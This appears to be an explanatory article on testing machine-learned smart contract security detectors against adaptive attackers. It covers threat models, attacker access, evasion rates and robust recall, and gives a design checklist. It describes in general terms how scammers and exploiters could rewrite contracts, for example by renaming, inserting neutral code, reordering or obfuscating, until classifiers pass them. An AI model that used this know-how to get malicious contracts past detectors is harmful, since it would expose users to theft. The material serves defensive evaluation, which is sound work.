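# Testing machine-learned smart contract security detectors against adaptive attackers

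## Smart contracts and the classifiers that screen them

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and that no single party can rewrite. The program holds assets and moves them according to its own rules. Most contracts have ordinary uses, such as keeping the accounts of a token. Some are written to steal from their users or from other contracts, and some contain mistakes that a thief can exploit. In *PhishingHook*, De Rosa, Queyrut and colleagues (2025) counted about 4 million new contracts in a single year on Ethereum, the largest blockchain that runs smart contracts. Nobody can read that many, so researchers and security companies train classifiers, which are statistical models that learn from labelled examples and then score each new contract.

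An attacker who knows that a classifier will screen a harmful contract can rewrite the code until the classifier gives it a low score. A test that ignores this possibility can badly overstate how useful the classifier is.

### From source code to bytecode

Developers usually write contracts in Solidity, a language made for the purpose. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* gives the example of a vending machine contract that keeps a count of cupcakes, sells them to anyone who sends at least 1 ether (Ethereum's currency) apiece, and lets only the owner restock. A compiler turns the Solidity code into bytecode, which the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) executes. The bytecode's instructions, called opcodes, perform operations such as adding or comparing numbers, writing to the contract's permanent storage and calling other contracts. De Rosa and colleagues count 144 opcodes as of Ethereum's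 Shanghai update.

To deploy the contract, its author sends the network a transaction that has the bytecode in its data field and no recipient, as Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 3* explains. The contract then has an address, and anyone can run its functions by sending transactions to that address. A caller picks a function by its selector, four bytes derived from the function's name and parameter types. For example, the selector for the standard token function transfer(address,uint256) is 0xa9059cbb. Public lists match selectors to likely function names, though Qin, Song and Gervais (2026) warn in *SCDBench* that one selector can match several functions.

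Anyone can download a deployed contract's bytecode, but few people can understand it. The source code is public only if the author publishes it, usually on a block explorer, a website such as Etherscan that checks the submitted source against the deployed bytecode. Explorers call this check verification, but it shows only that the two match.

Estimates of how many contracts lack source code depend on which contracts are counted. Qin and colleagues put the share of Ethereum contracts without verified source above 99%, while Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025), in *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, found that about 15% of the 50,000 contracts with the most transactions were closed. Both figures can be right because a few programs mass-produce contracts. Ren, He and colleagues (2024), in *LookAhead*, cite an earlier study in which 9,228 creator contracts had deployed 1.16 million others. A classifier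 that needs source code can therefore cover most of the busiest contracts but almost none of the total. It would also miss most known attack contracts in Ren and colleagues' sample, where only 6 of 375 contracts used in real thefts had verified source, compared with more than 85% of the benign contracts. Closed code alone is not evidence of a crime, since operators of trading bots commonly keep their code private to protect a strategy.

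Decompilers, which reconstruct source code from bytecode, only partly close the gap. Qin and colleagues gave language models 600 real contracts to decompile and replayed recorded test calls on the results. The best model reproduced 42 of the 600 perfectly on its first attempt. Much of the rest compiled and looked plausible, which is arguably worse than an obvious failure for anyone judging a contract by its reconstructed code.

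A theft from a contract is hard to undo because interactions with the contract are irreversible and no bank can intervene. Some contracts have an emergency pause, which helps only while the money is still there. Others sit behind a proxy, a small contract that forwards every call to a second contract containing the actual logic. The owner can often point the proxy at new logic later, which lets honest developers repair mistakes. Proxies complicate screening because the bytecode at the address users deal with may contain little besides the forwarding code, and the logic may change after it passes a check. Minimal proxies, the simplest form, made up 17% of the distinct bytecodes in a large random sample that Qin and colleagues drew from Ethereum.

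### Who hides what, and from whom

Research on evasion should distinguish at least three situations, because they differ in who gains from evasion, who runs the detector and how much time is available. Papers on evasion often treat "malicious" and "vulnerable" contracts as one problem.

A scam contract takes money from its own users. Ponzi contracts pay early investors out of the deposits of later ones. Honeypots appear to contain an exploitable mistake and trap the money people send to exploit it. In a phishing scam, the victim approves a transaction labelled, for example, "claim reward", and the transaction authorises the thief to empty the victim's account. The deployer gains if the detector passes the contract. The detector belongs in a wallet or a block explorer. In a wallet it must answer quickly, because users often sign within seconds of seeing a request. *The Deception Delta* (Schefold,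 2026), written at the state criminal police of Baden-Württemberg, adds a later user of the same detectors, the investigator who finds a suspicious contract without source code and asks a language model for a first opinion. The money may already be gone by then, but if the model mistakes a trap for an honest contract that someone else robbed, the police will look for an outside attacker who does not exist.

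An attack contract exploits a flaw in another contract rather than deceiving users, and its author often calls it only once. In July 2023 an attacker took more than $3 million from Conic Finance, a protocol (a financial service built from smart contracts), 36 seconds after deploying the attack contract. The threatened protocol or a monitoring service runs the detector, which has to classify the contract between its deployment and the first hostile call. This gap was at least 100 seconds in over 60% of the attacks that Ren and colleagues studied. A warning during the gap lets the protocol pause or refuse calls from the flagged address. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation*, aim to classify the contract earlier, while the deployment transaction waits in the public queue. This works only if the attacker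 uses that queue. Of the 506 attacks that Ren and colleagues first collected, 37 ran entirely during deployment and left no gap, and 29 used no contract at all. They excluded both groups, which is a fair way to define a research problem, but an attacker could use either method to avoid a detector limited to that scope.

The remaining situation is a planted flaw, where an author submits code for review with a weakness they mean to exploit later. In 2024, the project that maintains the Solidity language ran a contest for innocent-looking code with a hidden backdoor (Solidity, 2024). A real case came in May 2023, when the token holders who govern Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency comes from, approved an upgrade supposedly identical to an earlier one. The proposer had added a function and used it to claim an extra 1.2 million votes (The Block, *Attacker uses malicious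 proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*, 2023). Auditors, or whoever is about to adopt the code, run the detector. They normally have the source and can take as long as they like before approving it.

Most research on vulnerability detectors concerns flaws that developers introduce by mistake and want the detector to find. If such a detector misses a flaw after someone deliberately rewrites the code, that is evidence about its reliability, but it is a security threat only if someone planted the flaw.

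The three contract writers also differ in how freely they can change their code. A scam contract must still attract victims after the rewrite, and a planted flaw must go unnoticed by people who read the code. An attack contract only has to work. In Ren and colleagues' collection, 355 of the 375 attack contracts interacted with only one address, the attacker's own, so the code did not have to look legitimate to anyone else.

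### What the classifier takes as input

A classifier takes as input some representation of the contract, and every representation omits some information about it. Edits that change only the omitted information cannot change the classifier's score, so the choice of representation largely determines which edits are worth testing.

The five bytes 0x6080604052, an example from De Rosa and colleagues, disassemble into PUSH1 0x80, PUSH1 0x40 and MSTORE. Together, these instructions write the number 0x80 to position 0x40 in working memory.

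**Opcode counts** reduce this to two PUSH1, one MSTORE and zero of everything else. The counts keep the mix of operations but discard their order, the numbers they act on and their position in the program. *Towards Effective Detection of Ponzi schemes on Ethereum* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the frequencies of the most common opcodes and found that Ponzi contracts differed from other contracts about as little as they differed from one another. The best models in *PhishingHook* use only opcode counts. These results do not really conflict, because the scams differ and a model that combines many counts can pick up patterns that a comparison of overall frequencies would miss. They do suggest that the counts capture something only indirectly related to the theft itself.

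**Opcode or byte sequences** preserve the order of the code. *SCSGuard* (Hu and Xu, 2021), an early scam detector of this kind, cuts bytecode into overlapping runs of bytes. With runs of two, the example bytecode 6080604052 becomes 6080, 8060, 6040, 4052. A neural network then learns which runs, in which order, are associated with scams. Moving from single bytes to pairs raised the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, defined below) from 0.818 to 0.971 on Ponzi contracts. Such runs keep local context but mix instructions with data, since 0x80 here is a number, not an operation. Distant parts of a long contract are harder to relate, and some models truncate sequences that exceed their input limit.

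**Graphs** record how parts of a program connect. In a control-flow graph, the nodes are blocks of instructions and the edges are the jumps between them. Liang and colleagues instead run the contract on simulated investments and graph what happens. In a Ponzi contract's graph, one path leads from the amount received, through a comparison with a minimum, to a write that stores the investor's address. Another leads from the stored investment, through a check of the contract's balance, to a payment. These paths are much closer to what defines a Ponzi scheme than the jumps in a control-flow graph are. A graph discards layout and most naming, but its accuracy depends on the tool that builds it. Yang and colleagues report that existing analysers often mistake code for unreachable when the program computes a jump's destination as it runs, and a graph of observed behaviour contains only the paths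 that the simulated calls triggered.

**Source text** keeps the most information for a human reader. One line of the vending machine reads `require(msg.sender == owner, "Only the owner can refill.")`. The EVM enforces the condition, but the error message can be false, as can comments and function names. Source text therefore gives the author an additional way to mislead the detector. It can also contain code that never runs. *UPC Sentinel* (2025), a study of proxy detection, found leftover proxy contracts in the published source of 34 of the 209 instances it examined, although compilers omit such code from the bytecode.

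**Language-model prompts** can include any of these renderings along with a question. Qin and colleagues supply the list of opcodes and ask for Solidity, while Schefold supplies the raw hexadecimal string and asks for a security assessment with a risk rating. Liu and colleagues first use fixed templates to translate the bytecode into sentences such as "when this condition holds, the contract does that", partly because a conventional intermediate code was too long for the model's input in 87% of cases. Whoever builds the prompt therefore decides what information about the contract it keeps. Unlike an opcode count, the model's answer may also depend on how the question is worded.

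Some detectors use information beyond the contract's code. Ren and colleagues include the source of the deployer's money, since more than 70% of attack contracts had anonymous funding, compared with roughly 10% of benign ones. Attackers can't change this source by rewriting the contract, but they can change how they pay.

### Recall, false alarms and the evasion rate

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 contracts, of which 100 are bad, and flags 90 of the bad ones and 18 of the good ones. *Recall* is the share of bad contracts flagged, 90 of 100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of good contracts flagged, 18 of 900, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged contracts that are bad, 90 of 108, or about 83%. Precision falls when bad contracts are rarer, even if the detector stays the same. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

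Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when one class is small, as Hu and Xu point out. They had gathered 183 Ponzi contracts and 7,799 safe ones. A program that called every one of these safe would score 97.7% and catch nothing. (Their own Ponzi results need some care. A precision of 0.963 and a recall of 0.978 imply fewer errors than an accuracy of 0.922 does, so the three figures cannot all describe the same test set.)

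Each verdict depends on a score and a threshold. *SCSGuard* outputs a number between 0 and 1 and classifies the contract as a scam if the number is at least 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more bad contracts but also flags more good ones, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. Liu and colleagues report a recall of 92% for their detector and 65% for *LookAhead*. They also report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of good contracts passed, which implies false-positive rates of about 4.8% for their detector and 0.14% for *LookAhead*. Their detector therefore catches far more attacks but raises about 35 times as many false alarms on the same number of good contracts. Which is better depends on what an alarm triggers, since a protocol that halts trading at every alarm could hardly operate with a 4.8% false-positive rate.

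The basic *evasion rate* is the share of bad contracts caught by the detector that it misses after a valid edit, meaning one that leaves the theft, trap or flaw in working order. If a detector catches 90 of 100 bad contracts, then misses 36 of those 90 after their developers make valid edits, the evasion rate is 40%. Recall on all 100 drops from 90% to 54%, assuming the 10 missed at first stay missed.

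### *PhishingHook* as an ordinary evaluation

De Rosa and colleagues tested these classifiers in the usual way, but more carefully than most. They took the contracts deployed between October 2023 and October 2024 and looked up which of them Etherscan had labelled "Phish/Hack". They found 17,455 phishing contracts but only 3,458 distinct bytecodes, because many were identical minimal proxies. They kept one copy of each and added a similar number of unlabelled contracts as benign examples, for 7,000 in all.

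On this set they compared 16 models. Seven are standard classifiers fed with opcode counts. Three convert the bytecode into an image and use methods from picture recognition. Five treat it as a sequence, among them a reimplementation of *SCSGuard* and two versions each of the language models GPT-2 and T5. The last, ESCORT, is a vulnerability detector put to a new use. The test was ten-fold cross-validation: split the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and rotate until every part has served as the test. They did this three times, which gives 30 trials per model, with these average scores in percent:

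| Model | Input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | opcode counts | 93.63 | 94.23 | 92.76 |
| XGBoost | opcode counts | 93.43 | 93.74 | 92.88 |
| LightGBM | opcode counts | 93.39 | 93.80 | 92.73 |
| CatBoost | opcode counts | 93.10 | 93.62 | 92.30 |
| SVM | opcode counts | 92.60 | 94.53 | 90.21 |
| k-NN | opcode counts | 90.60 | 89.31 | 91.99 |
| Logistic regression | opcode counts | 83.91 | 82.03 | 86.38 |
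| SCSGuard | byte sequence | 90.46 | 90.95 | 89.35 |
| GPT-2, cut to length | opcode sequence | 89.95 | 90.39 | 88.91 |
| T5, cut to length | opcode sequence | 89.67 | 90.25 | 88.35 |
| GPT-2, sliding window | full sequence | 88.65 | 88.40 | 88.36 |
| T5, sliding window | full sequence | 85.41 | 87.49 | 85.40 |
| ECA+EfficientNet | image | 86.63 | 86.88 | 85.52 |
| ViT+R2D2 | image | 85.52 | 85.20 | 85.15 |
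| ViT+Freq | image | 79.11 | 77.71 | 80.23 |
| ESCORT | bytecode embedding | 55.91 | 55.78 | 55.91 |

The random forest, a vote among many decision trees, performs best, and giving the language models the whole contract did not improve their results. The paper's overall average accuracy of 89.07% excludes ESCORT; including it lowers the average to 87.0%. The table doesn't report a false-positive rate, but the class sizes allow an estimate. The random forest misses about 250 of the 3,458 phishing contracts and flags about 196 of the 3,542 benign ones, a false-positive rate of roughly 5.5%, so a wallet using it at that setting would warn its user about one harmless contract in eighteen.

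Two features of the data probably inflate the models' scores. The dataset excludes exact duplicates, but variants that differ only in an address or a constant can still land on both sides of a split, so the model may be tested on near-copies of contracts it trained on. Qin and colleagues filtered out such variants for their own benchmark. The labels matter more. Contracts are marked as phishing because Etherscan labelled them, and those that escaped notice are either absent or counted as benign, so the best-hidden scams are the least likely to appear in the test as phishing.

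Even if both problems were fixed, the held-out score would measure only how often the model recognises phishing contracts drawn from the same pool as its training examples. Attackers wrote those contracts before the model existed, so they could not respond to it. An adaptive attacker starts with one contract, considers the many ways of rewriting it that keep the theft working, and needs to find only one version that scores below the threshold. When recall on held-out data is 93%, recall against this attacker can be anywhere from zero to 93%, and adding more held-out data does not narrow that range.

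The way the random forest scores contracts gives a reason to worry about the lower end. Rare use of the GAS opcode, which reports how much computation a transaction has left, pushed the score towards phishing. De Rosa and colleagues suggest that careful developers check this budget before calling other contracts and that thieves usually don't. Skipping the check is a habit of the people who wrote the training examples, and the theft does not depend on it.

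The paper also includes a test over time, which comes closer to testing adaptive attackers. Three of the models were trained on contracts from October 2023 to January 2024 and tested on each of the following nine months. Performance held up fairly well, with an area under the monthly F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of 0.89 for the random forest, 0.84 for SCSGuard and 0.79 for the best image model. The paper concludes that the system is "resilient to evolving threats". The evidence supports this for drift, the ordinary month-to-month change in what scammers deploy, at least over nine months. But the scammers of 2024 were at most adapting to other defences, such as Etherscan's labels. None of them had access to this classifier's verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have used them.

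## What a test against an adaptive attacker has to specify

To find out how attackers would respond to a classifier's verdicts, a tester has to act as one, rewriting harmful contracts and checking whether the classifier still flags them. The result depends heavily on which attacker the tester imitates. An attacker with a copy of the model and a week to work will probably get more contracts past it than one who submits only one version of each. An evasion rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker could change.

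### The attacker

A description of an attacker usually covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses the same four elements. For smart contracts, it helps to split capabilities into the edits the attacker may make and the budget for finding them.

The attacker's goal is normally to get a bad contract past the detector. Some tests also count the reverse, rewriting harmless code until it raises a false alarm, which might serve someone who wants to discredit the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues add that attackers face a whole system, of which the model is only one part. A wallet may combine a classifier with a list of known scam addresses and a human review team, so a thief who fools the classifier may still be stopped by the list or the reviewers. A test of the classifier alone can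 still be useful, but its result applies only to the classifier.

Knowledge matters mainly through what the attacker can observe while searching.

| Access | What the attacker sees | How the search can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Features, algorithm, parameters and threshold | Score any number of versions privately and work out which features matter |
| Scores only | A number for each submitted contract | Keep edits that lower the number, drop those that raise it |
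| Labels only | "Flagged" or "passed" | Try versions until the verdict changes, with little sign of progress before then |
| No access | Nothing from the detector | Guess, or search against a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker controls |

Papers often call full access "white-box" and the rest "grey-box" or "black-box", but the definitions vary. Apruzzese and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who knows nothing about the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) uses it for an attacker who can send inputs to the model and read its answers. These attackers are very different, so a report should describe the attacker's access in plain words.

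An attacker can ignore extra knowledge, so with the same edits and budget, the best attack with full access must do at least as well as the best attack with scores, and so on down the table. If a labels-only search evades the detector more often than the full-access attack does, the full-access attack was badly built and its result overstates the detector's robustness.

The attacker's budget should cover computing time and human labor as well as queries, which are requests to the detector for a verdict. In *AttackBench*, a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for biasing comparisons by giving competing attacks different numbers of calls to the model. In *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) say testers should also count the attacker's computing time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 security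 papers on attacking or defending models and found that three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. They also examined a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Which attack was cheaper depends on how much a day of an expert's time costs.

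For contracts, the attacker's financial costs include network fees for each version deployed, and perhaps a new address after each alarm. But an attacker can deploy a successful version many times. The phishing contracts in *PhishingHook* had about five deployments per distinct bytecode, so a search that seems expensive for one contract may be cheap for a scam operation.

### The attack as a search

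Let x be a bad contract, s(x) the score that the detector gives it, and τ the threshold at or above which the detector raises an alarm. T is the set of edits that the test permits, including the option of changing nothing. An edit t turns x into t(x), and W(t(x)) = 1 means that the edited contract still works, in the sense that the theft, trap or flaw survives. The attacker is looking for

> an edit t in T such that W(t(x)) = 1 and s(t(x)) < τ,

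and has to find it before the budget runs out.

*Robust recall* is the share of all bad contracts for which no such edit exists. If R is ordinary recall and E is the evasion rate when the attacker always makes the best permitted edit, then

> robust recall = R × (1 − E).

Averaging a detector's miss rate over edited versions of a program can understate how often an adaptive attacker would succeed. In *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) applied eight automatic code transformations to each of several thousand C programs. One detector missed 9.9% of the vulnerable examples in their original form and an average of 74.8% after the transformations. That average describes an attacker who picks one of the eight transformations at random. An attacker who could pick the most effective one for each program would do at least as well (counting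 every program equally), and possibly much better.

Robust recall as defined here does not depend on the attacker's budget, because an evading edit can exist without any particular attacker finding it. A real test runs one search method with one budget and may miss some evading edits, so the recall it measures is an upper bound on robust recall.

### Why a failed search proves little

Suppose the detector from the earlier example, which catches 90 of 100 bad contracts, is tested with a search that tries a few hundred versions of each of those 90. The search finds working versions of 36 that the detector doesn't flag. The tester can produce these versions as proof, but the other 54 contracts may also have evading versions that the search never tried. The true evasion rate is therefore at least 36/90, or 40%, and robust recall is at most 54/100, or 54%.

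A different search evades detection with 30 of the 90 contracts, including 15 of the 36 from the first search. Together, the searches succeed on 51 contracts, so the evasion rate on this test set is at least 57% and robust recall is at most 39%. Averaging the two searches would give an evasion rate of 37%, which is lower than the 40% from the first search alone. Further searches can only raise the lower bound on evasion and reduce the upper bound on recall, or leave both unchanged.

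A test may end too early if it stops once extra effort brings few new evasions, because another kind of search, or another family of edits, could still find more. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports diminishing returns when the attack examines more candidates at each step. Such a pattern suggests that this search has found most of what it is going to find.

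In some cases, however, a test can give an exact answer. If T is small, the tester can try every edit in it. Sometimes the tester can prove the answer instead. For example, a deterministic classifier whose only input is opcode counts must give the same score to any two contracts with the same counts, so its robust recall against edits that only reorder instructions equals its ordinary recall. Neither approach covers edits outside T.

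The bounds also depend on counting successes correctly. If some of the 36 "evading" contracts no longer steal anything, 40% is not a lower bound on the evasion rate. The same is true if the detector's score varies from run to run and the tester counts a single low score as a success.

### Changing the numbers and changing the contract

A classifier works on features, the numbers it extracts from a contract. Researchers can take a shortcut by searching directly for numbers that the classifier would not flag. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this a feature-space attack. A problem-space attack changes the contract itself, and the resulting code must compile, deploy and work.

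The two differ because there is usually no way to turn a list of features back into a program. Suppose a feature-space attack on an opcode-count classifier calls for one more ADD. In the EVM, an ADD takes two numbers and leaves a result. To keep the rest of the program working, the attacker has to add instructions that supply the numbers and remove the result, which raises the counts of other opcodes. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. They may push the score in either direction, and the attacker generally can't compute their effect in advance. Removing opcodes is even harder, because the only contracts with the recommended counts may be ones that no longer send the attacker money.

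Let φ(x) be the feature vector of contract x. In the feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ, within limits Ω, that brings the detector's score for φ(x) + δ below the threshold. The contract the attacker can actually build has features φ(x) + δ + η, where η is the side effect.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about how problem-space and feature-space attacks are related. First, a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists, because an edited contract that evades the classifier has a feature vector, and the difference between that vector and the original one is a successful δ. Second, a feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker can reach every permitted feature vector with a valid edit. This condition roughly holds for images, where the attacker can set each pixel separately. For contracts, it holds at best for part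 of the input, such as the comments in source code, which the author can write freely.

Showing that no feature change δ within the constraints Ω evades the detector would establish robustness, provided Ω is loose enough to include every feature vector that a valid edit could produce. A limit on the size of δ, borrowed from image research, can easily break this condition, because an attacker can change a contract a great deal without stopping it from stealing. Successful feature-space attacks are weaker evidence. The true feature-space evasion rate is only an upper bound on the real rate for working contracts, and a finite search finds only some of the evasions, so the reported rate could be above or below the real one.

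Problem-space attacks can still be practical. Pierazzi and colleagues built a tool that automatically transplants code from benign Android apps into malicious ones. Given full knowledge of the classifier, it took a few minutes per app on average and could produce thousands of modified apps.

### Four constraints on the edits

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing a problem-space attack to state four constraints: the available transformations, the semantics to preserve, plausibility, and robustness to preprocessing. All four apply to smart contracts, though how much each matters differs between scams, attack contracts and planted flaws.

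The *available transformations* form the set T. *Smart Contract Security Beyond Detection* (Abdelaziz, 2026), a research outline for students, lists some candidates, including renaming identifiers, inserting neutral statements and reordering independent operations. Renaming a local variable changes the source text but not the opcodes, so testing an opcode-count classifier with it would show perfect robustness, but the result would be meaningless. T should also take into account Ethereum's limit on contract size and the fee it charges for each instruction executed.

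A test has to specify which behaviour an edit must preserve, known as its *preserved semantics*. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence relative to a set of tests that both versions must pass. An attacker doesn't need a semantics-preserving edit, which keeps all observable behaviour, but only an attack-preserving one, which keeps the theft, trap or flaw working. A test that allows only semantics-preserving edits leaves out some of the attacker's options and can understate the evasion rate. If the detector looks for vulnerabilities, the test also needs a separate check that the flaw is still there after the edit. Li and colleagues had experts confirm by hand that 200 transformed programs were still vulnerable, which took about 105 hours.

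*Plausibility* limits attackers whose code must fool victims or reviewers, as scams and planted flaws must. Li and colleagues, for instance, ruled out obfuscation (rewriting code to make it hard to analyse) because users may refuse obfuscated code from strangers. Normally only the attacker calls an attack contract, so a test of an attack-contract detector can usually drop this constraint. Dropping it enlarges T, so the same detector may have a lower robust recall than it would against scams.

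*Robustness to preprocessing* means that an edit still works after the detector has prepared the contract for the classifier. If the detector first removes code that can never run, inserting such code achieves nothing. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack for adding entries to an app's manifest that a simple check for unused permissions would remove. They formally require preprocessing to leave the edited object unchanged. This is stricter than necessary, since an edit may lose some of its effect and still evade detection. When the tester has the actual detector, it is easier to run every edited contract through the whole pipeline and let s be the final score.

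### Attacking the defence itself

Developers who learn that their detector is easy to evade will try to fix it, perhaps by retraining it on the evading contracts or adding a filter. Even if the new version catches all 36 contracts that evaded the old one, it may still be easy to evade, because the search chose those contracts for their low scores on the old model. An adaptive attacker would search against the new version, so the tester has to run that search too to learn whether the fix helped.

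The tester should also assume that the attacker knows about the fix. Pierazzi and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows how it works. Secrecy may well delay attackers, but a test that depends on it doesn't measure how much protection remains after a leak.

Researchers studying adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, were slow to learn that an attack must be adapted to the defence it tests. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and circumvented seven. Many defences of that period had been tested only against standard attacks. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against attacks described as adaptive. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*,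 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to circumvent all thirteen published defences they examined, reducing most to the accuracy of an undefended model. The original evaluations had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Researchers who tested defences for language models in 2025 reported similar results.

One of the thirteen defences replaced part of a neural network with a function that jumps abruptly when the input changes slightly. Attacks that follow gradients fail against it because the gradients are useless as a guide, but inputs that fool the model still exist. A test that uses only those attacks would therefore overstate the model's robustness. The same mistake is easy to make with contract classifiers. A random forest, the best model in *PhishingHook*, has no useful gradient, so its resistance to a gradient-based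 attack would be very weak evidence that it resists attackers who try edits and watch the score.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack that could work, including any preprocessing in the target, and looking for the one or two components on which a complicated defence depends. They also warn that the search must optimise a quantity that tracks the attack's success. A search that maximises the number of changed instructions in a contract, for example, can run for days without bringing the detector's score near its decision threshold. Their main conclusion was that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated, because each defence needs its own. If that is right, a fixed collection of edited contracts can catch known failures but can't show that a new detector withstands adaptive attacks.

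### Do real attackers search?

Many security practitioners doubt that criminals do anything like this. Apruzzese and colleagues make the best case for this doubt. They searched a public database of AI failures and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing-page detector, which had given uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing samples in July 2022. Most of these looked unlike anything in the training data, and the few that the researchers examined closely used tricks that were decades old. On this account, real attackers guess, and they often can't see the model's output, or see its effects only late and mixed with those of other defences. Facebook's spam system, for example, has early layers meant to stop attacks at scale, including the repeated queries that many published attacks need.

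Other papers make the same argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network intrusion detection, where outsiders cannot inspect the model or easily query it. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* concludes that published attacks on image classifiers work less well against live cloud services than their success rates suggest.

Raff and colleagues quantify the objection. An ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust one has accuracy A − z, and a share p of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does as much harm as any other error, and robust training adds no expense, the robust model is worthwhile only if z is less than A × p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be less than 0.95 percentage points less accurate.

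These are good reasons not to read a worst-case evasion rate as a forecast, but weaker reasons to skip the test. An adaptive attacker doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* notes that an attacker could search by picking candidate changes at random and keeping the best. There is some evidence of such behaviour in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), whose interviews turned up semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems in use.

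The phishing evidence also has a gap. It includes only pages the detector was uncertain about, so a page it confidently scored as harmless would not be in the sample. Attackers may keep using old tricks because they still work, and a detector that stops those tricks gives attackers a reason to try new ones. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future.

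The economics also differ for smart contracts. Raff and colleagues accept that robustness can be worthwhile when an attack costs far more than an ordinary error, for instance because the courts can't recover the stolen money. This is often true of theft from a smart contract. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, then under their cost equation the robust model can give up about 8.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.95. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, which an adaptive test could check.

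The objection seems to be more about which attackers to test against than whether to test. A result for an attacker with full access shows how badly the detector could fail, while a result for one who guesses or sees only labels is probably closer to what a deployed detector faces today. Reporting both guards against the charge of exaggeration without assuming that attackers will not improve.

### A design checklist

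The order matters, because choices made after seeing the results tend to favour whoever makes them.

1. Name the contract writer (scammer, exploiter or author of a planted flaw), the user of the detector, and the event that counts as success for the attacker.
2. Freeze the detector, including all preprocessing. Choose the threshold on separate data, then record ordinary recall and the false-positive rate at that threshold. Without a fixed false-positive rate, a detector could reach perfect robust recall by flagging everything.
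3. List the permitted edits and say whether they apply to source code or bytecode. Confirm that at least some of them can change the detector's input.
4. Decide how to check that an edited contract still works and, where other people will read it, that it looks plausible.
5. Pick at least two levels of access: the full model, and whatever a real attacker is most likely to have.
6. Set the budget in queries, computing time, fees and working hours. Give every attack under comparison the same budget, and charge it for failed attempts.
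7. Try random permitted edits as a baseline, then build a search for this particular detector.
8. Compare the results across access levels. If the better-informed attacker does worse, repair that attack before going on.
9. Combine the successes of all searches contract by contract. Report the evasion rate as a lower bound and robust recall as an upper bound, for the stated edits.
10. After any change to the detector, search again from the beginning, and keep the old evading contracts only to check that old failures have not returned.

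## Which edits preserve what a contract does

An edit is valid if it preserves what the test requires, which may be all of the contract's behaviour or only the theft, trap or flaw. Either standard needs an exact definition before anyone can check an edit against it.

### When two contracts are equivalent

Suppose someone calls contract c while the blockchain is in state σ. The call m consists of the caller's address, any payment and the input data. Its result has five parts that others can observe:

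> run(c, σ, m) = (success or failure, return data, storage changes, event logs, external calls).

Contracts c and c′ are equivalent if run(c, σ, m) = run(c′, σ, m) for every call m and every starting state σ. The comparison includes event logs, which are records that a contract writes for programs outside the blockchain, such as wallets. It also includes the order, recipients, amounts and data of external calls, including payments.

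The original and edited versions must have the same storage at each external call as well as at the end of execution. An external call hands control to another contract, which can call back before the calling function has finished. The balances it reads at that point depend on whether the function has already updated them.

A practical definition covers only the states that the contract can reach after deployment. Requiring the same behaviour from every starting state is stricter than most tests need. For example, suppose the constructor (code that runs once, at deployment) stores the number 100 and no function can change it. Replacing the stored number with a literal 100 changes behaviour only in states the contract never enters.

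Obfuscation research sometimes uses a much weaker definition. *BiAn* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that obfuscates Solidity source and takes its definition from work on ordinary software. If the original program ends normally, the new one must end with the same output, but if the original ends with an error, the new one may do anything. That exemption is dangerous for smart contracts, where refusing a call is often the most important thing a function does. For example, a version of the vending machine contract that let strangers refill the machine would satisfy the definition. BiAn's published example keeps its owner check, but a test that borrowed the definition could accept edits that remove access control, so equivalence for contracts should also cover failed calls.

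### Gas, code size and other hard cases

Ethereum charges for computation in units of gas, and almost any change to the executed instructions changes how much gas a call uses. If gas use counted as behaviour, hardly any edit would preserve a contract's behaviour. But a tester can't ignore gas, because a call that runs out of it fails. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026), developers replayed past transactions under the gas prices planned for Glamsterdam, an upcoming upgrade, and found that a small set of contracts may break or work less well even though their code is unchanged. A higher gas limit fixes most of the problems.

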